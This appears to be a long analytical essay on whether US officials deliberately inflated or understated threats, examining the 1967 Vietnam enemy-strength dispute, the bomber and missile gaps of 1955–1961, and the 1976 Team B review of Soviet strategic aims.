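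Officials can also mislead with true facts. In September 1967 Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, asked the CIA for a list of only the positive developments in the Vietnam War. According to Harold Ford's history for the CIA, the agency's director, Richard Helms, attached a note protesting that the list was not a true picture of the war. Rostow removed the note and gave the president the list, though every item on it could have been accurate. Outside government, choosing which questions to answer can have a similar effect. Benjamin Friedman describes think-tank analysts who answer only their sponsors' questions, so they write about how to fight a threat and rarely about whether it is worth fighting.

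Hiring and promotion are a third way that budgetary or political interests can inflate warnings. Suppose ten analysts study the same photographs and honestly estimate that the rival will have 20, 30, 30, 40, 40, 50, 50, 60, 80 and 100 missiles, an average of 50. The director promotes the three with the highest estimates and asks them to write the next report. Their estimates average 80, so the agency's figure rises by 60% even though no one has changed their mind and everyone reports what they believe.

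This makes it very hard to prove that an exaggeration was deliberate. An investigator could read every memo and question every author under oath without finding a lie. He would have to look at who was passed over for promotion and why. The director could answer that she promoted the three who worked hardest, or that vigilance is a virtue in an intelligence officer, and she might sincerely believe it. The bias may also arise without a director selecting for it. People who choose a career studying weapons are more likely than others to see threats that call for them, much as environmental analysts are usually environmentalists. Those who hope for a post in a future administration also learn which opinions will get them one.

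A lack of evidence of lying therefore does little to rule out a budget's influence on a warning. But a group of worried experts isn't evidence of a corrupt agency, because some people choose to work on a danger after looking into it and finding it serious. They would look exactly like the three promoted analysts.

### When rival interests correct one another

Pluralists, who see democratic politics as a competition among organized interests, reply that this competition exposes exaggeration. James Madison argued in *Federalist* 10 that factions in a large republic would check one another, and the political scientist David Truman later used similar logic to defend interest groups. If an army exaggerates an enemy's strength to get more soldiers, the air force may correct the estimate to protect its own budget. Exporters may play down a threat if the response would shut them out of a market.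 In the late 1950s, rival services disputed the Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missiles.

Competition corrects an exaggeration only if someone who knows the facts stands to lose if others believe it. Benjamin Friedman argues that such people are often missing in US defense politics. Each armed service's share of the defense budget has stayed about the same since the Kennedy administration. A service with a fixed 30% share gets $3 billion of every $10 billion added to the total, even if the increase was meant to counter an enemy that another service would fight. It gains more by staying quiet than by disputing the threat. Members of the defense committees have a similar understanding and rarely attack the claims that justify a colleague's base. Deficits further weaken the incentive to dispute threats, because borrowing hides costs that taxpayers and other programs would otherwise have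 to bear.

The check on exaggerated threats grows stronger again when money is short or when a policy hurts someone badly. Budget cuts set agencies against each other, and officials who disagree start leaking to reporters, who can then question the official line. During the Vietnam War, young men who might be drafted had far more at stake than $10, and Benjamin Friedman notes that they became better informed about the war and more likely to oppose it.

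An independent intelligence agency should also help, since its job is to be accurate. He thinks the CIA does restrain the armed services' estimates, but he also expects it to move towards them. The services may convince it, it may not want to be alone in its view, and the president it serves may already have accepted theirs. In 1967 the CIA did move towards the services' estimate, but that meant accepting a smaller estimate of the threat.

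### A smaller enemy in Vietnam

The US military command in Vietnam predicted in mid-1967 that the enemy would soon be losing troops faster than it could replace them. The command's order of battle, or count of enemy forces, was 292,000 that May. The CIA told the State Department that month that the real total was probably about 500,000 and might be higher. Sam Adams, the CIA analyst who had researched the question most thoroughly, had put it at 600,000.

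Most of the difference came from irregulars, such as part-time guerrillas and village militia. The command counted 112,760 of them and, according to the CIA's Saigon station, had not changed the figure for a year and a half. The CIA's estimating office thought there were probably 250,000 to 300,000.

The command's officers defended their figure by saying that the evidence on irregulars was thin, that such a shifting group was hard to classify, and that part-time militia mattered little in battle. But in messages to colleagues they gave another reason. In August General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, warned that counting the self-defense militia would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, when the command had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success," he wrote, and reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion".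 Robert Komer, who ran the pacification program, told the CIA's negotiators that including a figure for irregulars would produce a "politically unacceptable" total.

Helms sent his assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon in September to reach an agreement. Carver cabled that the officers there were "obviously under orders" to stay below 300,000. Within days he had accepted most of their position. Adams and Komer said that Helms had ordered Carver to give in, which Carver denied. Helms did not remember sending such an order but acknowledged that he had wanted the dispute settled and had not cared which figures the agencies chose. He was also quarreling with the military over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working, and Ford suggests that he did not want to fight on both issues. The CIA therefore had its own reasons to accept a number that most of its Vietnam analysts thought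 was too low.

| Date | Source | Enemy forces in South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | National Intelligence Estimate | 285,000 to 305,000 |
| May 1967 | Military command | 292,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA | About 500,000, possibly more |
| September 1967 | Saigon agreement | 249,000, plus 85,000 political cadres; irregulars not counted |
| November 1967 | Special National Intelligence Estimate | At most 208,000: 118,000 regulars and up to 90,000 guerrillas |

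The November estimate appeared to show that the enemy had lost nearly 100,000 men since the previous year. Much of the drop came from leaving people out of the count. The low numbers were in the conclusions, while the qualifications, that the categories had changed and that the enemy's full strength was considerably greater, were deep inside the text. A CIA review of a book about Adams describes the issue as "defined away". Adams also objected at the time to the estimate's claim that information had improved over the past year. In a memo the CIA has since released, he pointed out that the great improvement had come in 1965 and 1966, when US forces began capturing large numbers of documents, and that studies based on those documents had generally given higher figures.

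About eleven weeks after the estimate came out, communist forces attacked cities all over South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. Documents listed by the historian Edwin Moïse show that by late March 1968 the CIA had raised its figure for communist regular forces in November 1967 from 118,000 to 142,000. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, still used 118,000 as its starting figure.

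Some scholars see the dispute as an honest disagreement over whom to count. The political scientist James Wirtz argued that the two organizations defined an enemy combatant differently. Carver continued to defend the bargain, saying that the enemy's failure to follow up the offensive showed the lower figures had been about right. Whether to count a part-time village guard as a soldier is a fair question, but the two sides could have settled a disagreement about definitions by reporting two totals, one with the militia and one without. The command refused to allow any number for the militia.

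There is also direct evidence that some officers did not believe the low figures. Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran the command's count, privately told the CIA analyst George Allen in July 1967 that he agreed with the 500,000 estimate but had to stay within 300,000. Allen also reported that Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended the lower figure in Saigon, admitted years later that "of course" he had not believed it. Allen, an opponent in the dispute, is the only source for Graham's admission, but Hawkins and his former chief, General Joseph McChristian, testified to much the same effect in a 1984–85 libel trial. Moïse finds the officers' testimony about pressure from above convincing, but doubts that the White House was unaware, since Johnson seems to have known about much of what the official reports left out. If so, the low figures were mainly meant for the press and the public.

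Personnel changes may also have mattered. According to Blood, the command and the CIA seemed close to agreement early in 1967, until the leadership of the command's intelligence staff changed. McChristian, who had sent his superiors much higher figures for irregulars, left that summer, and his successor told Carver to take the command's numbers or leave them. This fits the hiring route, but the timing alone cannot show that anyone replaced McChristian to get lower figures.

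If interests cause the errors, warners would overstate or understate a threat depending on which serves them. An agency asking for money would overestimate its enemy, and a command that has to show results would underestimate the enemy it is fighting. A president has reason to play down a threat when he wants to cut the military budget, end a war or move money to a newer danger. Another essay for the Cato Institute asserts that Americans have inflated every threat they came to accept as significant in recent decades, and counts the Vietnam War as a costly result of inflating the communist threat. That can be true even though the command undercounted the enemy's forces, because exaggerating the communist threat made the war seem justified, while the low troop count suggested that the United States was winning.

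The prediction is useful only if one identifies the stake before looking at the error, because almost any error will suit some interest chosen afterwards. In the summer of 1967, General William Westmoreland, who headed the command, was asking for more troops. That would seem to give him a reason to report more enemies, but Komer told Carver at the time that higher figures would cause political trouble because they would come out while Westmoreland was making his request.

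## Was the missile gap deliberate inflation?

The missile gap scare lasted from 1957 to 1961 and concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents in about half an hour. In June 1961 US Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviets had at least 120 ICBM launchers, but they had four. The United States was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of histories the CIA published with its declassified records.

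The CIA, the State Department and several senators with presidential ambitions also overstated the Soviet force. They had different information and incentives, so whether the overstatement was deliberate has to be judged separately for each.

### The bomber gap

A similar scare about bombers preceded the missile gap. In July 1955 American air attachés at a Moscow air display counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet heavy bomber, flying past in three groups. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets owned about twice as many as they flew. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets had apparently sent the same ten planes around more than once.

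Analysts built the rest of the forecast on assumptions. They worked out the floor space of the Moscow bomber factory from German wartime photographs, assumed that it ran two shifts and that a second factory would follow, and concluded that the Soviets could have about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, adds that US planners had separately calculated that the Soviets would need about the same number to hit what Americans assumed were their targets. The two figures seemed to confirm each other, though both depended on guesses about what Soviet leaders wanted.

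In March 1956 the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 400 Bison and 300 Bear heavy bombers by mid-1959, but warned that they could not say this "with confidence". Forecasts from 1955 to 1957 reached 700 or 800 heavy bombers, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The Soviets never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers.

CIA economists found the mistake from the bombers' tail numbers. They saw planes whose numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never one ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This meant the factory was building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. It had a budget to protect, because a large Soviet bomber force justified a large American one. Army intelligence had the opposite interest and sided with the CIA. By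 1958, photographs from the U-2 spy plane had helped the CIA bring the estimate close to the true number.

### From Sputnik to the satellite photographs

In August 1957 the Soviets announced that they had tested an ICBM, and in October they launched Sputnik. Until then US intelligence agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. Garthoff calls the reaction to Sputnik "somewhat panicked". The agencies brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959 and allowed for as many as 500 missiles within a few years. (Garthoff says the 500 were projected for mid-1961. Kaplan says the end of 1962, or the end of 1961 if the Soviets rushed.) Kaplan argues that Air Force analysts had simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

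In November 1957 a panel of outside experts, the Gaither Committee, gave President Eisenhower a secret report warning that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground at Strategic Air Command (SAC) bases. Analysts thought that about a hundred missiles could wreck nearly all of these bases, whichever country had more. The warning depended on the Soviets having that many soon, and the committee had no way of knowing how little evidence there was for that. The report's gist leaked to the press within weeks, and Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, pressed for its release.

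Khrushchev encouraged the belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA's missile analysts accepted this as fact. Yet the Soviets had test-fired only six by August 1958 and 25 by August 1959, by which time a panel of consultants had expected 30 to 40. No one could find a launch site apart from the test range. The first Soviet ICBM was too big to move except by rail, so analysts knew roughly where to look, but the U-2 had covered only part of the rail network. Eisenhower suspended the flights for sixteen months under diplomatic pressure, and they ended after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960. Analysts therefore could not tell whether the Soviets had no other launch sites or had built them where the U-2 had not flown.

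Satellites settled the matter. The first successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The Soviets had decided to wait for a better missile because their first was clumsy and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. By September 1961 photographs showed that many suspected sites were either not missile sites or barely begun. The agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

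### What each agency estimated

Histories of the missile gap often quote a single US estimate when there were several. Garthoff, for example, cites the Air Force's 1960 forecast of up to 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963 as though it were the CIA's. The CIA's figure was 400, and the Army and Navy's was 200.

In February 1960, the agencies agreed in the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, though they leaned towards different ends of the range. That August, they could no longer agree on a range, and *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three possible Soviet programs, each with its own supporters. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list what the three programs implied for mid-1961. The agencies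 revised their figures again in June 1961, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, according to | February 1960 | August 1960 | June 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 185 | 200 | At least 120 |
| State Department | Upper part of 140–200 | Upper part of 150–200 | 75–125 |
| CIA | 140–200 (the shared range) | 150 | 50–100 |
| Army and Navy | About 140 | 50 | "A few" |
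| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In February 1960 the agencies nearly agreed on how many missiles the Soviet Union would have the following year, and all of them were badly wrong. That spring a working group searched for launch sites, checking about 95 suspected locations, and confirmed only the known test range. In August the Army and Navy cut their figure by almost two thirds, to 50, while the CIA settled near the bottom of the old range and the Air Force raised its figure. Kaplan mistakenly dates the Army and Navy's 50 to the February estimate, which makes the services look divided from the start.

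The Air Force's estimates differed most for later years. In June 1961 it projected 300 launchers by mid-1962, 850 by mid-1964 and 1,450 by mid-1966. The Soviet force leveled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965. It then grew quickly, outpacing US estimates, but did not reach 1,450 until 1971.

### Did the Air Force exaggerate for money?

The services' estimates matched their budget interests. The Air Force, which would get most of the missiles and bombers the United States built in response, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts whose internal history Bird and Bird reprint, counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and judged that these footnotes served the short-term interests of the individual services.

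The Army and Navy's low figures were the most accurate, but according to Kaplan, very few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously at the time, partly because the Army and Navy so plainly stood to benefit from them. The Navy's intelligence office also had a reputation for disbelief because its head had refused for years to accept that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

A dispute about Soviet troop numbers gives some further support to the budget theory. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut his armed forces of 3,624,000 by a third. The US estimate at the time was 4,325,000. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, ordered a review, and each American service submitted figures for its Soviet counterpart, which together exceeded even the old estimate. When the CIA pressed the services to justify their claims in detail, they often could not, and in May they accepted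 Khrushchev's figure as substantially correct. The Navy, which was so skeptical about Soviet missiles, had greatly overstated the number of Soviet sailors, as one would expect if each service exaggerated the enemy it would have to fight.

Garthoff's more mundane explanation for the overestimate is that the Navy had been counting ships and the Air Force planes, and neither had looked closely at personnel. The Army had looked more closely, but still assumed that Soviet divisions were at 70% of full strength when the average was about half that. Earlier estimates had been too low. Around 1952 the Soviets had nearly 6 million men under arms, but US estimates never went above 4.5 million.

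The Air Force's handling of evidence is harder to excuse than its figures. It did not share its list of suspected launch sites until the chairman of the missile intelligence committee, himself an Air Force colonel, formally requested it. In June 1961 it had about 20 possible sites under study besides those it thought well supported. It conceded that some might prove mistaken but added that "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them", so photographs showing that a site was empty could not count against its claim. SAC's own intelligence officers went further and told people in briefings that missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. One of their leaders, George Keegan, had trained in an advisory group whose job, as Kaplan describes it, was to imagine horrifying things the Russians might be doing and then look for the evidence.

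The Air Force was selective about remedies too. It took up the idea of spreading its bombers over more bases and keeping some in the air at all times, which would wear out planes and require new ones, but it resisted putting the bombers in underground shelters. Its officers said the shelters would cost too much, perhaps $10 billion or more, and might not work. Kaplan thinks the real reason was that shelters would have weakened the case for the other measures.

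The State Department had no missile budget, yet its estimates were nearly as high as the Air Force's. In August 1960 it placed the Soviet missile force for mid-1961 in the upper part of the range between the CIA's estimate of 150 and the Air Force's 200. The Air Force's interest in a larger missile budget can therefore explain little of its error about 1961. It could explain more of the error about later years. The Soviets had 91 launchers in mid-1963, but in June 1961 the State Department had expected 200 to 450 by then and the Air Force 550.

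The agencies also underestimated some Soviet weapons. In 1960 they expected the Soviets to build about 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could reach Europe and Asia but not the United States. The Soviets built 709. This is good evidence that the agencies did not exaggerate everything, but it is weaker evidence about the Air Force. In the August 1960 estimate, the other agencies expected the Soviets to have 750 of these missiles by mid-1963 and to reload most of their launchers. The Air Force added a footnote saying it believed every missile would have its own launcher, which implies 750 launchers. Its estimate was again higher than the other agencies', but this time it was close to what the Soviets built.

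Medium bombers are a better counterexample. Through most of the 1950s the other agencies relied on the Air Force's figures for Soviet aircraft, and from 1954 to early 1957 they forecast that the Soviet force of jet medium bombers would level off at about 700. By 1960 the force was more than twice that size. An intelligence service that reported whatever number would bring in the most money would not have forecast hundreds too few bombers, although these planes were less useful in a budget hearing because they could reach the United States only on one-way missions.

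During the Vietnam dispute over enemy troop numbers, officers privately admitted that they did not believe the figures they defended. Neither Kaplan nor the CIA's historians cite an Air Force officer who made a similar admission about Soviet missiles. The Air Force was still dissenting in September 1961, after new photographs had persuaded everyone else. If it had been lying, it would probably have stopped by then. Garthoff also notes that its view of Soviet aims, that Moscow sought decisive military superiority, reappeared in most estimates on the subject for thirty years.

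Air Force intelligence officers most likely believed their own estimates, but their belief was motivated. They started from a view of Soviet intentions that suited the Air Force, treated missing evidence as proof of Soviet secrecy, and worked in an organization that had every reason not to challenge them. Some may have inflated the figures knowingly, but the records do not prove it.

### Leaning towards the worst case

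The CIA's and the State Department's estimates need a different explanation. Garthoff writes that intelligence professionals tended to hedge towards the most plausible worst case. They believed that an underestimate could bring disaster and defeat, while an overestimate would only lead the country to over-prepare. Nobody asked policymakers directly which error they would rather risk.

The June 1961 estimate shows how this worked. Analysts reasoned that one large factory, which they had not found, could make 10 to 15 ICBMs a month at its peak. If it took 18 months to reach that rate, the factory would have made 200 to 300 by mid-1961, leaving 125 to 200 for the armed forces after tests and space launches. The analysts then estimated that the Soviets could build 50 to 100 launchers a year, based on their "sense of the tempo of the program", although the only launch site they had identified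 for certain was the test range. The estimate therefore described what the Soviets could comfortably have done, with a generous allowance for what the United States might have missed.

Some analysts knew that the evidence could support a lower number. The CIA's briefing notes from May 1961 gave the agency's estimate as 50 to 100, and added that a rigid interpretation of the evidence could lead to fewer than 50. The year before, Roland Inlow, one of the agency's leading missile analysts, had calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to half a million construction workers, and nobody could explain why there was no trace of them. Even those who gave low estimates hedged. The Army believed that at the start of 1960 the Soviets could have fired only a few ICBMs in an emergency, probably from the test range, but it thought it "prudent to assume" for planning purposes that they had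 an operational force.

The State Department was the most open about presenting a worst case. Its intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, argued in June 1961 that policymakers needed to know the largest force the Soviets could have as well as the probable one. He put the largest at 200 launchers and the probable force at 75 to 125, and wrote that 200 was "definitely less likely than one half as large". Both estimates were far too high, but presenting them this way was honest because readers could tell the worst case from the probable one.

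In 1959 the secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the intelligence agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Some senators suspected that the method had been changed to get a better answer.

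There is some evidence that analysts hedged to protect themselves, which is not quite the same as hedging to protect the country. A week after Gates testified, two Senate committees questioned Dulles about why the estimate had come down. Parkinson and Potter call it the roughest missile-gap hearing on record and write that the senators' skepticism influenced the next several estimates. If so, it probably discouraged further cuts, since the CIA's figures did not rise. An analyst who watched that hearing would have learned that lowering an estimate of Soviet missiles was dangerous even when the evidence supported it. But Dulles responded by setting about 30 people to work on finding the missiles, which someone interested only in avoiding blame would have had less reason to do.

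Garthoff's account does not easily explain the estimates of shorter-range missiles, because estimators who leaned towards the worst case should have overestimated those too. He blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary shares one's own priorities. Americans worried mainly about weapons that could cross an ocean and expected the Soviets to put those first, but the Soviets were more concerned about American and allied nuclear forces near their borders. Fear of blame may also have been strongest for missiles that could reach the United States, since no inquiry would have been as harsh as one into a surprise attack there. That would fit the pattern, but there is no direct evidence for it.

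Overestimating Soviet forces as a precaution also had drawbacks. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. Garthoff adds that the estimators treated Soviet plans as fixed, and seldom considered that if the United States built missiles to counter a Soviet force that did not exist, the Soviets might respond by building one.

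The CIA now describes the estimates as "reasonable, although erroneous" in *What was the Missile Gap?*. The agency is an interested party, but the description is mostly fair for its own figures. The Soviets were testing a working missile, boasting about mass production and hiding everything else. The figure of 150 was harder to defend after the fruitless search of spring 1960, and the agency had abandoned it by September 1961. The agency's overestimate looks like an honest error that caution made larger. So does the State Department's, and Hilsman deserves credit for labeling his worst case as one.

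The Army and Navy came closest, and they had an interest in a low figure. But that interest was just as strong in February 1960, when they accepted a figure of 140. The evidence changed between then and their later, lower estimate. In the summer of 1960, the Army correctly objected that its colleagues were wrong to reject negative evidence as insufficient.

### What the politicians knew

In the summer of 1958, Senator Symington's former assistant, Thomas Lanphier, told him that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Lanphier now worked for Convair, which made the Atlas, the first American ICBM, and a bigger Soviet program would have meant bigger orders for the company. Symington took the claim to Dulles and brought Lanphier to a second meeting. Dulles had an interagency committee investigate. It found no evidence of more than six ICBM tests and suggested that Lanphier's sources had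 been counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

Lanphier was wrong about the tests, but he had noticed a real contradiction. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use, so a country that had run six could not be about to deploy hundreds. He concluded that the test count was too low. Over the following months Dulles and his staff concluded instead that the forecast was too high, so Lanphier had helped correct an exaggeration that served his own company.

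Symington was not persuaded. On August 29, after three meetings with Dulles, he gave Eisenhower a letter saying that the intelligence agencies were misleading the president. Kaplan writes that nobody in the Senate knew how widely the agencies disagreed, and that Symington and his colleagues heard only the Air Force's figures. That was probably true in 1958 but not after January 1960, when Dulles told the senators questioning him, including Symington, that the Air Force expected considerably faster growth than the other agencies did. Symington wanted to be president, and by then he had reason to know that his favorite source was the outlier. He may well have trusted it anyway, having once run the Air Force. His warnings were at least threat emphasis, and if he went on using the high figures without mentioning the others, he was inflating the threat.

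Eisenhower had stronger reasons for doubt. In 1958 he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the forecast had been based on a second factory that the Soviets never built and on production rates that proved wrong. Eisenhower then felt safe resisting the missile gap scare. He told Symington that nobody in Air Force intelligence could know everything senior officials knew, but he could not mention the U-2. In January 1961, in his last State of the Union message, he called the bomber gap a fiction and said the missile gap showed every sign of being another.

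Eisenhower was right, though he had gone further than his own intelligence agencies, which in February 1960 still expected at least 140 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. Symington wrote in a 1958 letter that the United States was due to have only 65 Atlas missiles ready in 1961. Eisenhower also had a political reason to play down the danger, since he was defending his military budget. If the Soviets had built what the CIA expected, historians would now be asking whether he had deliberately understated a threat.

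The same comparison counts against the charge that John F. Kennedy deliberately inflated the gap. In a Senate speech in August 1958, he warned that a Soviet lead in missiles would let Moscow advance around the world behind a nuclear shield, and he used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 campaign. Dulles briefed him in July 1960, after he won the Democratic nomination. If Dulles gave him the CIA's own figures, Kennedy would have heard that the Soviets would have about 150 ICBMs by the middle of 1961, more than twice the planned American number. Those figures would have supported his claim of a gap even if he didn't believe the Air Force. Only the Army and Navy's estimate of 50 would have given him reason to doubt that there was one.

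Kennedy's argument was weaker when he went from claiming a missile gap to claiming that it threatened national survival. The agencies wrote in February 1960 that even 400 to 500 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961, far more than they expected, would not give Moscow decisive superiority. The Soviets would still have to expect retaliation from bombers already in the air, aircraft carriers and missile submarines. A voter who heard only about the missile gap would not have learned this. But there is no good evidence that Kennedy privately thought the gap was false, and the CIA's best estimate supported its existence. He sought votes by stressing a danger he had reason to believe in, which is threat emphasis, and he left out the uncertainty.

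The truth was inconvenient for Kennedy's administration. In February 1961 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House quickly said that it had not finished studying the question. In spring 1963 Kennedy asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a history of how the episode had come about. If Kennedy had knowingly made up the gap, he would have had little need to ask, though he might have wanted a study showing that everyone else had believed in it too.

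## What did Team B get wrong, and was it inflation?

After the missile gap, US intelligence made the opposite mistake. The agencies could now count Soviet ICBMs accurately by satellite, and their forecasts for the next year or two were good, but their longer-term forecasts were far too low. In 1976 a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, argued that the agencies were still underestimating the Soviet Union. The panel was largely right about the 1960s but mostly wrong about what came next.

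### The underestimates of the 1960s

Garthoff compares the estimates of that decade with the number of ICBM launchers the Soviets went on to have.

| Year of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

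The highest figure in the 1964 forecast was about half the true number. Even the Air Force, which had badly overstated the Soviet force in 1961, expected only 600 to 900 launchers by 1970. Its budget interest had not changed, so something else must also have shaped its numbers.

The estimators assumed that Soviet leaders wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", meaning enough missiles to survive an attack and retaliate. A few hundred well-protected missiles would have been enough. In 1964 the agencies agreed, without dissent, that the Soviets would not try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers, and they repeated this for four years. Garthoff finds their reluctance to predict such an attempt hard to understand. The estimators applied American deterrence theory to the Soviets but overlooked that the United States, which also said it wanted only to deter an attack, was deploying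 more than 1,000 ICBMs.

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a prominent nuclear strategist, drew public attention to evidence he had published that intelligence agencies had persistently underestimated the Soviet nuclear threat. Pipes (1986), the historian who led the panel, writes in *Team B*, his defense of it, that the public still remembered the missile gap and assumed that the agencies exaggerated. Also around 1974, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defense spending from 6–8% of the country's output to 11–13%. The higher share could mean more weapons, or only that the same weapons cost more, but it added to the doubts about the agency's work.

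Wohlstetter's criticism was fair about the 1960s, but by 1974 the agencies had largely stopped making that mistake. In 1972 the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had frozen the number of missile launchers on both sides, so there was little left to underestimate. Some forecasts already overestimated Soviet progress. That same year the agencies predicted that a new Soviet heavy bomber would enter service in 1978, but it did not appear until 1988.

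### How the panel was chosen

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, scientists, retired officers and other public figures, thought the estimates were too complacent. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to have outsiders analyze the same evidence as the agencies. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) recounts how William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put the board off by suggesting that it first examine an estimate already under way. The agencies' chiefs unanimously supported him. The board examined the estimate, found weaknesses and repeated its request in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

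There are two accounts of why Bush agreed. Colby had also ordered an internal review of the CIA's record on Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic aims. The board's former executive secretary, quoted by Pipes, said the review was so damning that Bush had no choice. *It's Time to Bench Team B*, by POGO, a watchdog group critical of the exercise, attributes the decision to political pressure. Ford faced a strong challenge from the right in the Republican primaries, and the Pentagon under Donald Rumsfeld was trying to undermine détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. Both accounts may be true, since a bad record would have made the pressure harder to resist.

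The exercise had three outside panels. Two dealt with technical questions, Soviet missile accuracy and air defenses, and the Senate committee found their exchanges with the agencies' analysts productive. The third dealt with Soviet strategic objectives and is the one people usually mean by Team B.

The CIA chose Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, to lead this panel after approaching two other people. It gave him a list of possible members, mostly military officers and defense scientists. He took two generals from the list and proposed nine other people, seven of whom the agency approved. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms control specialist. Another was Daniel Graham, a retired general who had just left his post as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. As a colonel in Saigon in 1967, Graham had defended the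 low count of enemy forces.

Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledged that the panel's members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their assignment was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates said. Nobody asked a panel whether a good case could be made that those aims were less threatening. An organizer who chooses members this way knows roughly what the answer will be.

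### The argument about American thinking

The panel's main charge was mirror-imaging, which means guessing a rival's motives by asking what one would want in the rival's place. Pipes explains that this is easier than asking what people with the rival's history and beliefs would want, but it is often wrong. A man who buys a knife may be a chef or the leader of a street gang, and examining the knife will not show which.

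American strategists mostly thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterrence, because each side could destroy the other even after being attacked first. Team B argued that the estimators had assumed Soviet leaders thought the same way, and so treated each new Soviet weapon as one more deterrent. It blamed this assumption on the estimators' reliance on "hard" data, such as satellite photographs and missile telemetry, and their neglect of "soft" data, such as Soviet military journals, speeches and history.

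Soviet military writers discussed how to fight and win a nuclear war. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to win one and might feel that it was within their grasp. It argued that they saw no conflict between deterrence and victory, because the best way to paralyze the American deterrent was to ensure that any nuclear exchange would favor the Soviet side. Moscow could then use its conventional forces and political pressure more freely. The panel thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. It also complained that analysts judged each Soviet program separately, found none decisive, and missed their combined effect.

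*The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), an internal CIA review of the estimates since 1960, accepted a good part of this. The reviewers agreed that the estimates had mirror-imaged. Soviet planners had considered a doctrine of assured destruction under Khrushchev but dropped it in the mid-1960s, and the evidence for this was already in the soft data. The Soviet rocket forces had grown out of the artillery, a branch that values numbers, so analysts who had studied their history would have been more likely to expect more than parity. The reviewers also agreed that the estimates rarely considered Soviet programs as a whole.

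They were less impressed by the panel's own view of Soviet aims, which they called "asserted, not documented". They also found that the panel had sometimes wrongly accused the estimates of mirror-imaging. On antisubmarine warfare and beam weapons, for instance, the estimates had discussed how the Soviet approach differed from the American one and still reached a less alarming conclusion.

The reviewers also rejected the charge that estimators had played down the Soviet buildup because bad news would hurt détente. They attributed the low missile forecasts of the 1960s to ordinary reasoning about how long existing programs would run, how soon the missiles would become obsolete and what else the Soviets had to pay for. The CIA was an interested party in this dispute, but the clearest examples of political pressure that Garthoff describes pushed estimates toward a greater threat. In 1969 Henry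 Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, pressed the CIA to reconsider its finding that a new version of a Soviet missile did not carry several independently aimed warheads. The finding contradicted a public statement by Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense. The agency changed the wording but kept the finding, which turned out to be correct. A few months later Laird's office objected to a paragraph that said the Soviets could not attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Richard Helms, the CIA director, deleted it, and the State Department put it back as a dissent.

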